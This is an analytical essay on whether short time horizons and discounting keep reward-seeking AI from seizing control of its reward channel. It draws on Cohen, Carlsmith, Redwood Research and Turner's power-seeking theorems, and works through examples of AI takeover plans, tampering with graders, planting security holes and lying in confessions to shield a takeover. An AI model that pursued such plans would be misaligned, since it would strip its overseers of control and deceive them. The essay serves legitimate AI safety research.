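# Time discounting as a limit on long-term power seeking by reward-motivated AI

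## The short-horizon argument and the background it needs

Reinforcement learning trains an AI system by scoring what it does. A grader gives each result a number, called the reward, and training software adjusts the system so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more common. Some AI safety researchers worry that a capable system trained this way could come to want reward for its own sake. It would then have a motive to take lasting control of whatever delivers the reward, displacing the people who currently run it.

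One reply, the short-horizon argument, is that an AI gains little from control whose benefits come far in the future if it cares little about reward next year, or cares only about its score on the current task. The argument is appealing because, if it holds, one kind of misaligned AI would be a good deal less dangerous without anyone having to fix what it wants.

### What it would mean to want reward

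In the standard reinforcement learning setup, a program called the agent chooses actions, and after each one it receives an observation and perhaps a reward. For a chess program, the reward may be 1 for a win and 0 otherwise. For a language model, it may come from automated tests of code the model wrote, or from a second model that predicts what human raters would like. The simplest training methods, policy gradients, change the agent's parameters so that each action becomes more or less likely in proportion to the reward that followed it.

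This procedure changes a language model's parameters, often without the model ever seeing its reward score, whereas a dog trained with biscuits receives each one and remembers it. In Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, a podcast interview with an AI safety researcher then at Oxford, the host instead compared training to taking ten dogs from a litter, breeding from the one that does the task best, and repeating. The descendants will be good at the task, but they need not know that anyone was measuring performance.

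One hypothesis is that training produces agents that want reward. Cohen thinks this is likely in very capable agents. He imagines an agent that faces one unfamiliar video game after another. To do well, it has to find out each time what counts as success, and it can only do that by treating something it observes, such as the score on the screen, as evidence about its goal. For Cohen, an agent that does this is trying to maximise reward in every sense that matters. *Fitness-Seekers*, a January 2026 essay from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, gives a different reason to expect reward-seeking. Seeking reward is a simple goal that applies in every training task. It also needs no extra reasoning about distant plans, which training never uses and might therefore weaken. Redwood also sees early signs of such motives in current models.

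A reward-seeker, or reward-motivated AI, is an AI that wants high reward for its own sake. That reward may be the literal number in the training code, the score a reward model would assign, or simply success by the training criteria. Redwood Research counts all of these. OpenAI uses "reward-seeking" more broadly, for any model that represents its grader and fits its behaviour to what it believes the grader rewards. This includes a model that wants approval only to protect some other objective. The short-horizon argument does not cover such a model, because its other objective may concern the distant future.

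Reward reaches the AI through a physical process called the reward channel. The channel consists of the graders, the code, the hardware, and the people in charge of them. It includes the people because they can rewrite the grader or switch off the machine.

### Episodes and discount factors

An episode is the set of actions that training reinforces with a shared reward. For a coding model, it might be everything the model does between reading a bug report and submitting a fix, with one score at the end. Episodes don't always match conversations. Redwood Research points out that if developers train a model to review its work and confess to cheating, and reward the confession separately, the confession is a separate episode. Work from several transcripts can also share one reward. *Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) instead defines an episode by time, as roughly the horizon over which training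 actively pressures the model to optimise.

An on-episode reward-seeker cares only about the reward for the current episode. Its own future and that of its copies and successors matter to it only if they affect that reward.

Concern for later reward can also fade gradually. An agent with a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, values a stream of rewards r₀, r₁, r₂, … at

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

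so that each step of delay multiplies the weight of a reward by γ. Suppose the reward is 1 at every step forever. Call the total S. Everything after the first step is the same stream again, one step later, so S = 1 + γS, and therefore S = 1/(1−γ). This is the effective horizon. With γ = 0.9 an endless stream of full reward is worth only as much as 10 undiscounted steps; with γ = 0.999 it is worth 1,000. The measure is rough. At γ = 0.9 about 35% of the value still lies beyond the tenth step, though only half a percent lies beyond the fiftieth.

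Suppose the agent can either earn 0.8 per step forever by doing its work, or earn nothing for 20 steps while it seizes the reward channel and then collect 1 per step forever. Suppose also that the seizure is certain to succeed. With γ = 0.9, working is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8, and seizing is worth 0.9²⁰ × 10, or about 1.2. With γ = 0.999, working is worth 800 and seizing about 980. Only γ differs between the two cases. Seizing becomes the better option once γ exceeds about 0.989, an effective horizon of about 90 steps. The length of that horizon in clock time depends on the length of a step, which could be a single word of output or a day's work.

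### Why full reward would not be enough

In that example, taking control raised the agent's reward from 0.8 to 1. In a 2022 paper, *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne argued that we shouldn't expect even an AI already getting the maximum reward to leave people alone. Two of them made the same case for general readers in The Conversation, in *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*.

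The argument starts with a magic box that displays how good the world is as a number between 0 and 1. A camera reads the number and passes it to the agent as reward. The agent's observations so far fit two hypotheses: reward follows the number on the box, or reward follows the number the camera sees. A clever agent can test which is right by holding a piece of paper with a different number in front of the camera. It will find that reward follows the camera, and from then on it will work to control what the camera sees.

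The agent wants the 1 to stay in front of the camera, but something might always damage the camera. Cohen and Hutter list threats ranging from asteroids and cosmic rays to "meddling humans". Using more energy can always make the camera a little safer. In the interview, Cohen said that if an agent can raise its chance of maximal reward for the next million years from 1−10⁻⁶ to 1−10⁻⁷, it will pick the actions that do so. The host asked why the agent would not do something easier, such as overwriting the part of its own memory that holds the reward. Cohen answered that people would notice and shut it down, so it would also have to stop anyone from interfering. People need energy too, for growing food among other things, but the agent would want all of it to build a fortress around its camera.

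Cohen says the conclusion rests on assumptions, and he discussed six of them on the Hear This Idea podcast. First, the agent forms hypotheses about the source of its reward at least as well as a human would. Second, it plans rationally under uncertainty, so it sees the value of testing those hypotheses. Third, it does not begin with an overwhelming bias towards the hypothesis its designers had in mind. (A chess program probably does have that bias, since "winning brings reward" is far simpler than any theory about computers in the physical world.) Fourth, the agent gives up little by experimenting. Fifth, some course of action available to the agent would lead to it taking over. Sixth, a sufficiently advanced agent beats weaker opponents when winning is possible.

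None of the six assumptions specifies a time horizon, but the host noticed that the argument seemed to need an agent that adds up reward over all time. Cohen agreed, saying that an agent might care only about its next five rewards, or discount later rewards severely, and that "a sufficiently myopic agent shouldn't behave this way". ("Myopic" is the field's usual word for an agent with a short horizon.) The assumption that an agent loses little by experimenting then fails, because an experiment takes up a larger share of the time the agent cares about. Cohen found it hard to imagine that something optimising reward over the next hour would try to take over the world.

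Cohen did worry that an agent that cares about reward until a timer goes off might be able to break the timer. We would then need to estimate how long breaking the timer would take, which may be far less time than conquering the world would. He was also nervous about extending the horizon to see how much foresight is safe. The article in The Conversation raises the possibility of banning agents that use a lot of computation and make long-term plans in settings where people are present.

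Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter had earlier built the same idea into a theoretical agent called BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence), described in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (2019). When it is not learning from a human mentor, BoMAI maximises only the expected sum of rewards up to the end of the current episode. It runs on a computer in a sealed room with an operator, who types in the rewards. If the operator presses the button that opens the door, the episode ends before the door moves, and any remaining steps give zero reward. BoMAI can therefore affect the outside world only after the episode's rewards are fixed, so gaining power there would not increase the rewards it maximises.

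*Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2021), the journal version, proves under a further formal assumption that the agent eventually learns this fact about its situation. Nobody could run the design, because it would have to simulate the entire world and many alternatives. Still, it shows that a short horizon does not make an agent ignorant, since BoMAI learns from all its past episodes but maximizes reward only in the present one. The design also depends on its sealed room as much as on its short horizon, and the ordinary AI systems to which people apply the short-horizon argument have no such room.

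### The five premises

Written out, the argument needs these premises:

1. The AI wants reward for its own sake.
2. Its concern for reward falls steeply with time, or stops at a limit such as the end of the episode.
3. Lasting control of the reward channel pays off mainly after that limit.
4. Nothing inside the limit makes seizing control worth its risk.
5. The limit persists as the AI thinks, acts and goes through further training.

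If all five conditions hold, the AI has little reason to secure the reward channel far into the future. Protecting it for a million years would be worth almost nothing to the AI, however little effort that took.

Premises 3 and 4 are similar but cover different rewards. Premise 3 concerns decades of guaranteed reward, which would come too late to influence the AI. Premise 4 concerns whatever the AI could get sooner. If an AI can raise its score this afternoon by tampering with the grader, discounting long-term reward doesn't weaken its motive to do so, or to lock out the staff if the tampering requires it. Premise 5 is needed because the other four describe an AI at a single moment, while developers retrain their models and a capable model may think about its own goals.

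The conclusion is also narrow. A short-horizon reward-seeker may still cheat on tests, flatter its graders and corrupt its own score within the episode.

People have mostly made the argument in passing. In the discussion under *Behaviorist RL reward functions lead to scheming*, a post on the Alignment Forum, one commenter argues that developers always base rewards on what the AI did over some bounded time T. The AI should then find sneaky power-seeking appealing only if it increases its reward within T, and T is currently small. *Open Problems with Myopia* makes a similar argument about deception. If deceiving its trainers means giving up reward now for reward later, an agent with a limited time horizon should have no reason to deceive them.

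### Carlsmith's comparison with schemers

Joe Carlsmith's report for Open Philanthropy gives the fullest treatment. It is mainly about schemers, AIs that perform well in training as part of a plan to gain power later. He estimates about a 25% chance of substantial scheming in a goal-directed model that understands its own situation and is trained by baseline methods. He thinks on-episode reward-seekers are also misaligned, and expects them to take control of the reward process whenever that would bring more reward on the episode, but he finds schemers scarier.

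Time horizon is a large part of the difference between a reward-seeker and a schemer, which aims at takeover from the beginning. Carlsmith considers a case where neither a takeover nor seizing the reward process will be feasible for at least six months. A reward-seeker whose episodes are shorter than that has no incentive to work towards either, or to help other AIs that are doing so. If it found evidence of their plans and could earn more reward by giving it to humans, it would.

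A reward-seeker is also easier to catch than a schemer. Developers can run what Carlsmith calls an honest test, in which they put the AI in a contained setting and truthfully tell it that it controls every part of the process that assigns its reward. A reward-seeker should give itself the highest score it can, since anything the developers do about it afterwards falls outside the episode. A schemer may judge that it will get more by waiting, and the developers do not know what to offer it. The test depends on the AI believing the offer. Redwood Research thinks it may well not, because the AI cannot rule out that the developers will interrupt it as soon as it misbehaves and train the behaviour away.

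A reward-seeker and a schemer may also differ in the quality of their work. Carlsmith's example is a request to hack a computer so that a blue banana appears on its screen. Anyone can check whether the banana is there, so the developers can give full reward for success, and a reward-seeker has no reason to hide its ability. A schemer might have one, and it might also plant security holes in a laboratory's code for a later escape. Carlsmith likens the difference to that between software optimised to impress a naive supervisor and software optimised to embezzle from the company. A weak supervisor can fail to detect either problem, but would much rather have the first. The difference matters to Carlsmith because he is thinking mainly about early systems that are not wildly smarter than people. If people know what such a system wants and can keep control of it, they can get useful work out of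 it, which could include a great deal of safety research.

Carlsmith does not treat the time limit as secure. It is less reassuring when episodes are longer, and developers who want AIs to carry out long tasks may train them on long episodes. A model might also care about its score at all future times. If it wants a number in some database never to change, it has a reason to hold power indefinitely, even if it earned that number with ten minutes of work. He warns that developers could accidentally encourage this by revising the rewards for old episodes.

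Redwood Research reaches a similar conclusion about "fitness-seekers", a wider class that includes reward-seekers and AIs that want something close to reward, such as continued deployment. In *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*, it concludes that they are in many ways "notably safer" than classic schemers, partly because separate instances generally do not share a goal, but that they still warrant substantial concern. For on-episode reward-seekers, it argues that much of the takeover risk depends on how long the AI believes its episode to be once it has dangerous powers. An AI that collects its reward after building a single training environment is unlikely to have time to disempower anyone, while one that regards its whole deployment as one episode may have months.

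## Discount rates, episode limits and other kinds of short horizon

The second premise of the short-horizon argument covers both an AI that gradually cares less about reward the later it comes and an AI that stops caring about reward beyond some limit. Researchers call both "myopic". *Open Problems with Myopia* describes a "time-limited myopic" agent as having "a time discount rate of zero". This must mean a discount factor (γ) of zero, so that only the present reward counts, because an economist would take a discount rate of zero to mean perfect patience. *Non-myopia stories* uses "episodic myopia" to mean caring only about what happens in the current training episode. An AI can be short-sighted in one of these ways and not in another, so it helps to test each one on the same case.

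Suppose an AI does coding work every day and earns an average reward of 0.8 a day out of a possible 1. It finds a way to gain control of its grader. This would take a week, during which it would earn nothing, and afterwards it could give itself a reward of 1 a day for as long as it kept control. Suppose also that the plan is certain to work, so only the AI's time horizon can hold it back. If the AI cared equally about every day, it would lose 5.6 in reward during the week and gain an extra 0.2 on each later day. It would make up the loss after 28 days of control, on day 35.

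### Exponential discounting

With a discount factor of γ per day, steady work is worth 0.8/(1−γ) to the AI and the takeover is worth γ⁷/(1−γ). The takeover is better when γ⁷ is more than 0.8, which requires a γ above about 0.969, or an effective horizon longer than about 32 days. An AI with an effective horizon of a week or two would keep coding. The threshold depends strongly on how much reward the AI is missing. If honest work already earned it 0.99 a day, it would need an effective horizon of almost 700 days for the takeover to be worth the lost week.

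Exponential discounting never brings the weight of later reward to zero. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, a 2016 thesis, defines an agent's horizon as the number of steps needed to cover all but a fraction ε of the total weight, which for exponential discounting is log ε / log γ, rounded up. At γ = 0.9, 99% of the weight falls within the first 44 steps. The last 1% still counts, so the AI would accept permanent control of the grader if it could have it without giving up any reward, even if the control only began in a year. Exponential discounting protects the grader only when the AI would have to give up reward now to take control.

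These figures assume that one step lasts one day. A discount factor applies to each step, so the horizon in clock time depends on how long a step lasts. Tallec, Blier and Ollivier (2019), in *Making Deep Q-learning Methods Robust to Time Discretization*, distinguish physical time from "algorithmic time", which counts the agent's actions. If a step lasts δt seconds, the horizon in clock time is about δt/(1−γ) seconds. Speeding up a robot from 10 actions a second to 50 without changing γ therefore cuts its horizon to a fifth. Keeping the same horizon requires a γ closer to 1. *Timescale Separation Enables Deep Reinforcement Learning Control of Rotating Detonation Engine Mode Transitions* (2026), a paper on engine control, starts from a desired clock horizon T and sets γ = 1 − δt/T. In one of its setups, steps of 10 time units and a horizon of 100 give a γ of 0.9.

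An agent with γ = 0.999999 has an effective horizon of a million steps, which is under three hours at 100 steps a second and about 2,700 years at one step a day. At the faster rate, the agent would take 60 million steps during the week-long takeover, and reward at the end of it would have a weight of about 10⁻²⁶. At the slower rate, the same week would reduce the weight of later reward by less than 0.001%.

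For a language model, a step could be a single token (a word or part of a word), a command sent to another program, or a whole conversation. The model also takes no steps while nobody is running it. If it discounts by the step, a year in storage adds no discount, and reward just after that year counts almost as much as reward today. So even if we know that an AI has a γ of 0.99, we don't know how much it discounts reward that is a week away.

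### Hyperbolic discounting

People and animals often discount in a different way, as Fedus, Gelada and colleagues (2019), in *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons*, point out. Under hyperbolic discounting, reward after a delay t has the weight

1/(1 + kt)

where k is a positive number that sets how fast the weight falls at first. With k = 1 per day, reward tomorrow counts for a half, reward the day after for a third, and so on. At first this agent seems much less patient than one with γ = 0.9 per day, for which tomorrow's reward still counts for 0.9. But the hyperbolic weight falls more and more slowly. From day 34 onwards it is the larger of the two, and after a year it is 1/366, while the exponential weight is about 2 × 10⁻¹⁷. (Hyperbolic discounters can also change their minds about a plan merely because time has passed.)

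Over an endless future, the hyperbolic weights add up to infinity. With k = 1 they are 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. The third and fourth add up to more than 1/2, as do the next four and the next eight, so the total eventually passes any number. Fedus and colleagues note that values can therefore be infinite even when each reward is bounded, and they consider only episodes that end. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting* (2022) proves that if the weight is 1/(1 + kt) raised to a power α, the total is finite for bounded rewards when α is above 1 and diverges when α is 1 or less. Ordinary hyperbolic discounting has α = 1, the largest value at which the total diverges.

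For the coding AI, permanent control is worth a week of lost reward whatever the value of k, because the loss is finite and the discounted value of the extra 0.2 a day grows without limit. But that value can grow extremely slowly. With k = 1 per day, the takeover breaks even only after about 650 years, so an AI that expected to lose control within a century or two would not attempt it. With k = 0.01 per day, at which reward loses half its weight in 100 days, the takeover breaks even in about 40 days. Unless the AI expects to keep control for centuries, then, the value of k matters more than the fact that the sum is infinite.

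A sensible agent might discount hyperbolically if it does not know how dangerous its world is. A perfectly patient agent with a constant chance of 1−γ of dying at every step will make the same choices as an immortal agent with discount factor γ, since γ is the mortal agent's chance of surviving each step. Fedus and colleagues use an earlier result by the biologist Peter Sozou, who showed that if the agent's uncertainty about the rate of danger follows an exponential distribution with mean k, its chance of surviving to time t is exactly 1/(1 + kt), which is a hyperbolic curve. The curve flattens because an agent that has survived for a long time is probably in one of the safer worlds.

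The short-horizon argument applies poorly to an AI that discounts future reward only because people might cut off that reward. Taking control of the grader could remove this risk, and the AI would then have no reason to discount. Discounting that doesn't come from such a risk would continue after the takeover.

Some discount functions also produce a horizon that grows with age. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* includes "power discounting", which gives reward on day t of the agent's life a weight of t^−β, with β above 1. With β = 2, half of the remaining weight always falls within a period about as long as the agent has already lived. The coding AI would reject the takeover during its first four weeks and go ahead with it after that, although the weight it gives to any particular date never changes.

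### Valuing later reward and foreseeing it

All these formulas describe how much an agent values later reward, which is different from how far ahead it can predict or plan, though the two can look alike from outside. Gabaix and Laibson (2022), in *Myopia and Discounting*, study agents that are perfectly patient but can only estimate the future through noisy simulations. Such an agent combines each simulation with its prior expectation. Suppose it expects a typical plan to be worth 10, and its simulation of this plan gives 20. If it trusts both equally, it will estimate 15. Simulations of more distant payoffs are noisier, so its estimates of them stay closer to 10. Its choices therefore respond less to distant payoffs, as if it discounted them. If the variance of the noise grows in proportion to the delay, the weight on the simulated value is exactly the hyperbolic 1/(1 + kt).

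A patient AI with poor foresight might leave its grader alone because it can't tell whether taking control of it would bring more reward six months from now. A better model of the world could change its decision. An AI with a discount factor of γ = 0.9 per day could predict the next century perfectly and still keep coding, because it would give almost no weight to reward six months away.

Arun's *Recursive forecasting* describes a fictional AI, Requiem, that can foresee later events but isn't motivated to predict them accurately. Its one-month forecasts are better than those of the best human forecasters. When its developers ask about an election three months away, it gives a polished answer that turns out to be wrong, even on intermediate questions that it should have been able to answer. In training, the developers had always rewarded Requiem soon after it answered. For questions that took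 longer than about a month to resolve, the reward depended on how good the answer looked at the time, so Requiem learned to make those answers look good.

Weak planning can even make control more attractive. An AI might care about reward years from now but only be able to plan a fortnight ahead. It couldn't work out which detailed course of action would lead to reward in the end, but control of the grader would help it in almost any future, and it could get that control within a fortnight. So evidence that an AI plans badly over long periods is not evidence that it has the kind of short horizon the argument needs.

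### The end of the episode

An on-episode reward-seeker gives full weight to reward up to the end of the episode and none to anything later. If the coding AI's episodes last an hour, the week-long takeover is worth nothing to it. If an episode lasts 90 days, a takeover that starts on the first day earns 83, against 72 for honest work. Once fewer than 35 days remain, the AI earns more by working honestly, so it no longer has a motive to start a takeover. It would not give up any reward for control that begins after the episode ends, whereas an exponential discounter would still give up a little.

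Carlsmith distinguishes two concepts of an episode. The incentivised episode is the period over which training pressures the model to optimise. If training ran from 1 January to 1 July 2023, the incentivised episode can't be longer than six months, because no update to the model could have depended on anything that happened later. It may be far shorter. The intuitive episode is a natural-seeming unit that the developers have chosen to call an episode and that ends with a reward, such as a game of chess or a conversation with a user.

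The incentivised episode often coincides with what developers call an episode, but it doesn't have to. In one of Carlsmith's examples, an agent can either take a reward of 1 for itself each day or give a reward of 10 to the next day's agent. The developers call each day an episode, but if training pushes the agent to give, the incentivised episode is longer than a day.

Carlsmith cites 2020 experiments by Krueger and colleagues on this kind of problem. Simple policy gradients produced agents that took the reward for themselves. Q-learning, which estimates how much reward each action tends to bring, produced agents that gave almost 90% of the time under some settings, even though the algorithm ignored reward from later episodes. Carlsmith explains that an agent that usually gives has usually received a gift from the day before, so Q-learning associates giving with high reward. Developers who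 treat each working day as an episode could similarly be wrong to conclude that a week-long plan is beyond the coding AI's horizon.

Carlsmith admits that the incentivised episode is hard to define precisely. Suppose a supervisor is very good at predicting how many gold coins an action will eventually bring, and rewards the model immediately based on that prediction. The updates then carry information about the distant future, even though nothing in that future caused them. Carlsmith's definition excludes such predictions. This exclusion can matter a lot for a model that comes to want gold coins, but it matters less for a reward-seeker, which gets what it wants as soon as the supervisor makes a favourable prediction.

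A self-check that is rewarded separately counts as its own episode, so one transcript (the full record of a model's work on a task) can contain two episodes. OpenAI has tried a similar early method, which it announced in *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025). After the main task, the model writes a second output, a confession, which is rewarded only for honesty. Barak, Wu and colleagues explain that a model that cheated can collect the reward for admitting it and still keep the reward it got by cheating.

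Suppose the coding AI has to write such a confession every evening during its week-long takeover. If it cares only about reward in the current episode, it has no reason to protect the takeover when it confesses, because an honest account earns the most reward and the grader it was trying to capture gives reward in a different episode. An AI that cared about reward in both episodes would have a reason to lie, because the confession could alert people in time to stop the takeover, even though it would not directly lower the takeover's reward.

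### Calendar-time myopia

An AI might instead ignore anything that happens after a certain amount of clock time, regardless of which episode it belongs to. Redwood Research thinks many reward-seekers and similar AIs would be myopic in this way and not care about events years away, because their success in training depended only on more immediate consequences.

If the coding AI cares only about the next 30 days, the takeover earns 23 and honest work earns 24, so it carries on coding. If it cares about the next 60 days, the takeover earns 53 and honest work earns 48, so it prefers the takeover. This limit moves forward with the AI, while the end of an episode stays fixed. An AI with a 60-day window will therefore find the takeover just as attractive next month as it does now.

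An episode limit can exclude rewards that a calendar limit allows, and vice versa. A beyond-episode reward-seeker also cares about reward in other episodes, such as those of every copy of the AI with the same weights. With hour-long episodes and a 60-day window, it could gain from a week-long takeover even though no single episode was long enough for one. Conversely, a forecast might take ten minutes to write and three months to grade. An on-episode reward-seeker would care about that grade, but an AI that ignored everything more than a month away would not.

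Arun proposes a way to get useful forecasts from an AI that values nothing more than a month away. In August, the developers ask it to predict what it will say in September about its October forecast of a November election. In September they reward it according to how accurate that prediction was, and in October they do the same for its September answer. In November they reward the October forecast according to the actual result. No reward comes more than a month after the answer that earned it, yet each answer depends indirectly on the result of the election. So a one-month limit on what an AI values does not prevent its work from having longer-term effects, because developers can still get it to work towards a result three months away.

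### Caring about a single action

The "return-on-the-action seeker" has the narrowest goal in Redwood Research's account. Policy gradients strengthen each action in proportion to its return, the discounted sum of the rewards from that point on. This seeker values only the return of its current action for its own sake, not the returns of its other actions, even those in the same episode.

This horizon can still be long, because an action's return can include reward from much later. Developers usually give a language model one reward at the end of an episode, and in that case every action has the same return. If the coding AI's episode lasts 90 days, its first action on Monday gets credit for the final score. The AI then has as much reason to begin the takeover as an on-episode reward-seeker would. Its aims at different actions need not conflict even if rewards are spread through the episode.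 Redwood Research notes that with exponential discounting, the AI can leave the next choice to its next action, because it ranks the remaining options the same way at both.

Incentives for different actions can conflict when training credits those actions by different standards. Suppose a supervisor scores each action separately for whether it looks suspicious, and adds the result to that action's return. An on-episode reward-seeker would accept a low score for one action if that action helped the takeover enough. A return-on-the-action seeker might leave the suspicious step for some other action, and if it did this every time, the plan would never be carried out. Redwood Research considers it nearly impossible to take over with a single action, but finds this little reassurance, since an AI that gained control of the reward could easily reward the actions that had helped. It also finds this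 kind of goal less plausible when each action is a single token, because of limits on computation.

### Which version of the second premise survives

Exponential discounting supports the version of the premise in which concern for reward falls steeply with time. To apply it, we need to know γ and the length of a step, and gaining control must require the AI to give up something now. Ordinary hyperbolic discounting supports only a weaker claim, that an AI with a large k will ignore control it expects to lose within a few centuries. If the AI expects permanent control, the premise fails for any k. Poor foresight doesn't support the premise, because it limits what the AI can predict without changing what it wants.

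In the strongest form of the premise, the AI's concern stops completely when the episode ends. This holds only for on-episode reward-seekers, and the limit is only as short as the episode the AI cares about. Calendar-time myopia also stops concern completely, even for beyond-episode reward-seekers, provided the window is too short for a takeover to be worthwhile. Caring about the return on a single action adds no time limit of its own. It bears on the fourth premise instead, since an AI that won't sacrifice the return on one action for the sake of another may find a takeover too hard to be worth the risk.

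## Formal results on patience and power

The coding AI had only two options and one goal. Several researchers have tried to prove more general results on how patience affects an agent's interest in power, across many goals and environments. Their results support part of the short-horizon argument. Patience matters a great deal when power takes time to acquire and the agent has to give up reward on the way, but it hardly matters when the agent can get power immediately or without giving up reward.

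### Power in a Markov decision process

Most of these results use a simple model called a Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states the environment can be in, a set of actions, and a rule giving the chance of each next state. "Markov" means that this chance depends only on the current state and action. Each state has a reward, and γ discounts later rewards as before. A policy is a rule that picks an action in every state, and an optimal policy earns at least as much discounted reward as any other.

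Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, use this model to turn an everyday idea of power into a number. On this idea, power is the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. Money gives people power because it helps with most things they might want, and a person in physical restraints has little power because most goals are out of reach. To measure the power of a state, we can draw a reward function at random, work out the most discounted reward an agent could earn from that state onwards, and average over many draws. Turner and colleagues then subtract the reward of the state the agent is already in, which it can't influence, and rescale the result so that it stays finite as γ approaches 1:

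POWER(s, γ) = (1−γ)/γ × average of [V\*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here R(s) is the reward in state s and V\*(s, γ) is the best discounted total from s. The capitals mark the technical quantity.

Suppose each state's reward is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. A shutdown state that the agent can never leave has a POWER of 1/2, the average of one such reward. If the agent can either stay in its current state or move to a neighbouring state and stay there, the current state has a POWER of 2/3, the average of the larger of two rewards. In general, the largest of n rewards averages n/(n+1).

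POWER depends on γ when options arrive at different times. Imagine one room with two exits, each leading straight to a lasting outcome, and another room with a single corridor, at the end of which the agent can choose among five lasting outcomes. The room with two exits has a POWER of 2/3 at every γ. The room with the corridor has

(1−γ) × 1/2 + γ × 5/6

because the agent first has to take whatever reward the corridor holds. With γ near 0, the agent cares only about what it can reach in one step, so it has more POWER in the room with two exits. With γ near 1, the five distant outcomes count for more. The rooms are level at γ = 0.5.

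Patience can also reduce POWER. In an example from Turner and colleagues, an agent can stay where it is or visit a neighbouring state that it must leave immediately. The agent's POWER is 2/3 when γ is near 0 and falls to 7/12 as γ approaches 1. Suppose the neighbouring state has the higher reward. An impatient agent cares almost only about the next step, when it can collect that reward, while a patient agent also cares about later steps and can collect the reward only on every other one.

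### Which theorems need a patient agent

To define what "most" goals favour, Turner and colleagues take any reward function and consider every permutation of its rewards among the states. They say that most goals favour an option if at least as many of these permutations favour it as favour the alternative, which includes ties.

In the main example of "Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power", an agent can enter a room on the left, enter a room on the right, or go into a shutdown state. If we relabel the states, the right-hand room offers everything the left-hand room does, but the agent can settle in either of two states there and in only one on the left. Swapping the rewards between matching states turns any reward function that makes going left strictly better into one that makes going right strictly better, so reward functions that favor left can never outnumber those that favor right. The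 argument does not depend on how patient the agent is. The paper proves that states with more options, in this sense, have at least as much POWER for most reward functions at every discount factor γ from 0 to 1. Under a further condition on how the agent can reach the two sets of states, moving to the larger set is also optimal for most reward functions at every γ.

However, these theorems require the larger set of options to contain an exact copy of the smaller set, including its timing. If the smaller set offers a lasting outcome one step away and the larger set lies at the end of a corridor, the larger set contains no such copy, because its lasting outcomes begin later. Turner and colleagues say that the required symmetries are hard to satisfy.

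Turner and colleagues' more widely applicable theorems assume γ = 1. In the version they use, a perfectly patient agent maximises its long-run average reward and ignores temporary reward. That average depends only on the agent's lasting pattern of visits, meaning which states it keeps visiting forever and how often. They prove that such agents tend to end up where more of these patterns are available, and tend to avoid any one particular state if they could settle in others. Shutdown is usually a single state with no way out, so under most reward functions the agent does better by avoiding it. In Pac-Man, a player caught by a ghost stays on the "game over" screen, while a player who survives can still reach thousands of lasting patterns. Staying alive is therefore better under most reward functions, even though few of them resemble the game's score.

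Only part of this carries over to an agent that discounts a little. POWER changes smoothly with γ, so an action that leads to strictly more POWER at γ = 1 also does so when γ is close enough to 1. How close it has to be depends on the environment. The paper leaves to future work which actions are optimal for agents with γ near 1. It conjectures, but doesn't prove, that such agents would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others.

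The action that leads to more POWER is also not always the better one. Turner and colleagues give an example with γ = 1 in which one action leads to a state with a POWER of 3/4 and another to a state with a POWER of 2/3. The second action is still optimal for two-thirds of random reward functions, because the extra options are a detour for those goals.

### One outcome now or several later

Impatience can quickly reverse the preference for more options, as a small calculation shows. Suppose a short path leads at once to a single lasting outcome. A long path takes k extra, unrewarded steps and then offers a choice among n lasting outcomes. Each outcome's reward per step is again a random number between 0 and 1.

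Let x be the reward at the end of the short path and m the best reward at the end of the long one. The short path is worth x/(1−γ) and the long path γᵏm/(1−γ), so the long path is better when x is less than γᵏm. Since x is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the chance of that is γᵏm for any given m. Averaging over m gives

probability that the long path is optimal = γᵏ × n/(n+1)

With three outcomes and one extra step, the long path is optimal for 75% of reward functions as γ approaches 1 and 37.5% at γ = 0.5. Adding outcomes cannot raise this share above γᵏ, because n/(n+1) never exceeds 1. When γᵏ is below one half, the long path is therefore optimal for fewer than half of reward functions, however many outcomes it offers.

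The table gives the effective horizon, 1/(1−γ), at which the long path becomes optimal for half of all reward functions.

| Extra steps without reward | Horizon needed with three outcomes | Horizon needed with unlimited outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 steps | 2 steps |
| 7 | 18 steps | 11 steps |
| 30 | 74 steps | 44 steps |
| 365 | 901 steps | 527 steps |

For long delays, an agent choosing among three outcomes needs an effective horizon about 2.5 times the delay. With unlimited outcomes, the horizon must still be about 1.4 times the delay. These percentages are shares of randomly drawn goals, so they aren't estimates of how likely any real AI is to seek power.

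If the long path has no extra steps, γ drops out of the formula and the probability is n/(n+1) however impatient the agent is. The theorems that hold for every γ describe this case. If an AI could take over its grader as quickly as it could do anything else, a small γ would give it no reason to hold back.

The absence of reward along the way matters too. Suppose each intermediate state has its own random reward, as states do in the standard version of the model. The probability becomes

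(1−γᵏ)/2 + γᵏ × n/(n+1)

which is never below one half. At γ = 0.5, with three outcomes and one extra step, it is 62.5% instead of 37.5%. So what puts off the impatient agent in the original example is the reward it has to forgo, and a delay on its own would not be enough. An AI that could gain control of its grader gradually, while earning its usual reward for ordinary work, would be in the more worrying version of the example.

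### Changing the reward instead of the patience

A low γ cannot rule out any particular pattern of behaviour unless we also know what the agent is rewarded for. Turner and colleagues prove this in their Proposition E.30. Given a reward function and a discount factor, then for any other discount factor between 0 and 1, we can construct a new reward function that has exactly the same optimal policies.

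For example, suppose an agent can go either to a state that gives a reward of 0.6 per step forever, or to a waiting state that gives no reward but leads to a state that gives 1 per step forever. At γ = 0.9, the two branches are worth 6 and 9, so the agent waits. At γ = 0.5, they are worth 1.2 and 1, so it takes the first branch. But if the rewards are 3 in the first state, 4 in the waiting state and 5 in the final state, the branches are worth 6 and 9 at γ = 0.5, so even the impatient agent waits.

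The general recipe starts with the value that the patient agent places on each state. The new reward in a state is this value, minus the discounted value of the best available next step:

R′(s) = V\*(s, γ) − γ′ × best expected V\*(next state, γ)

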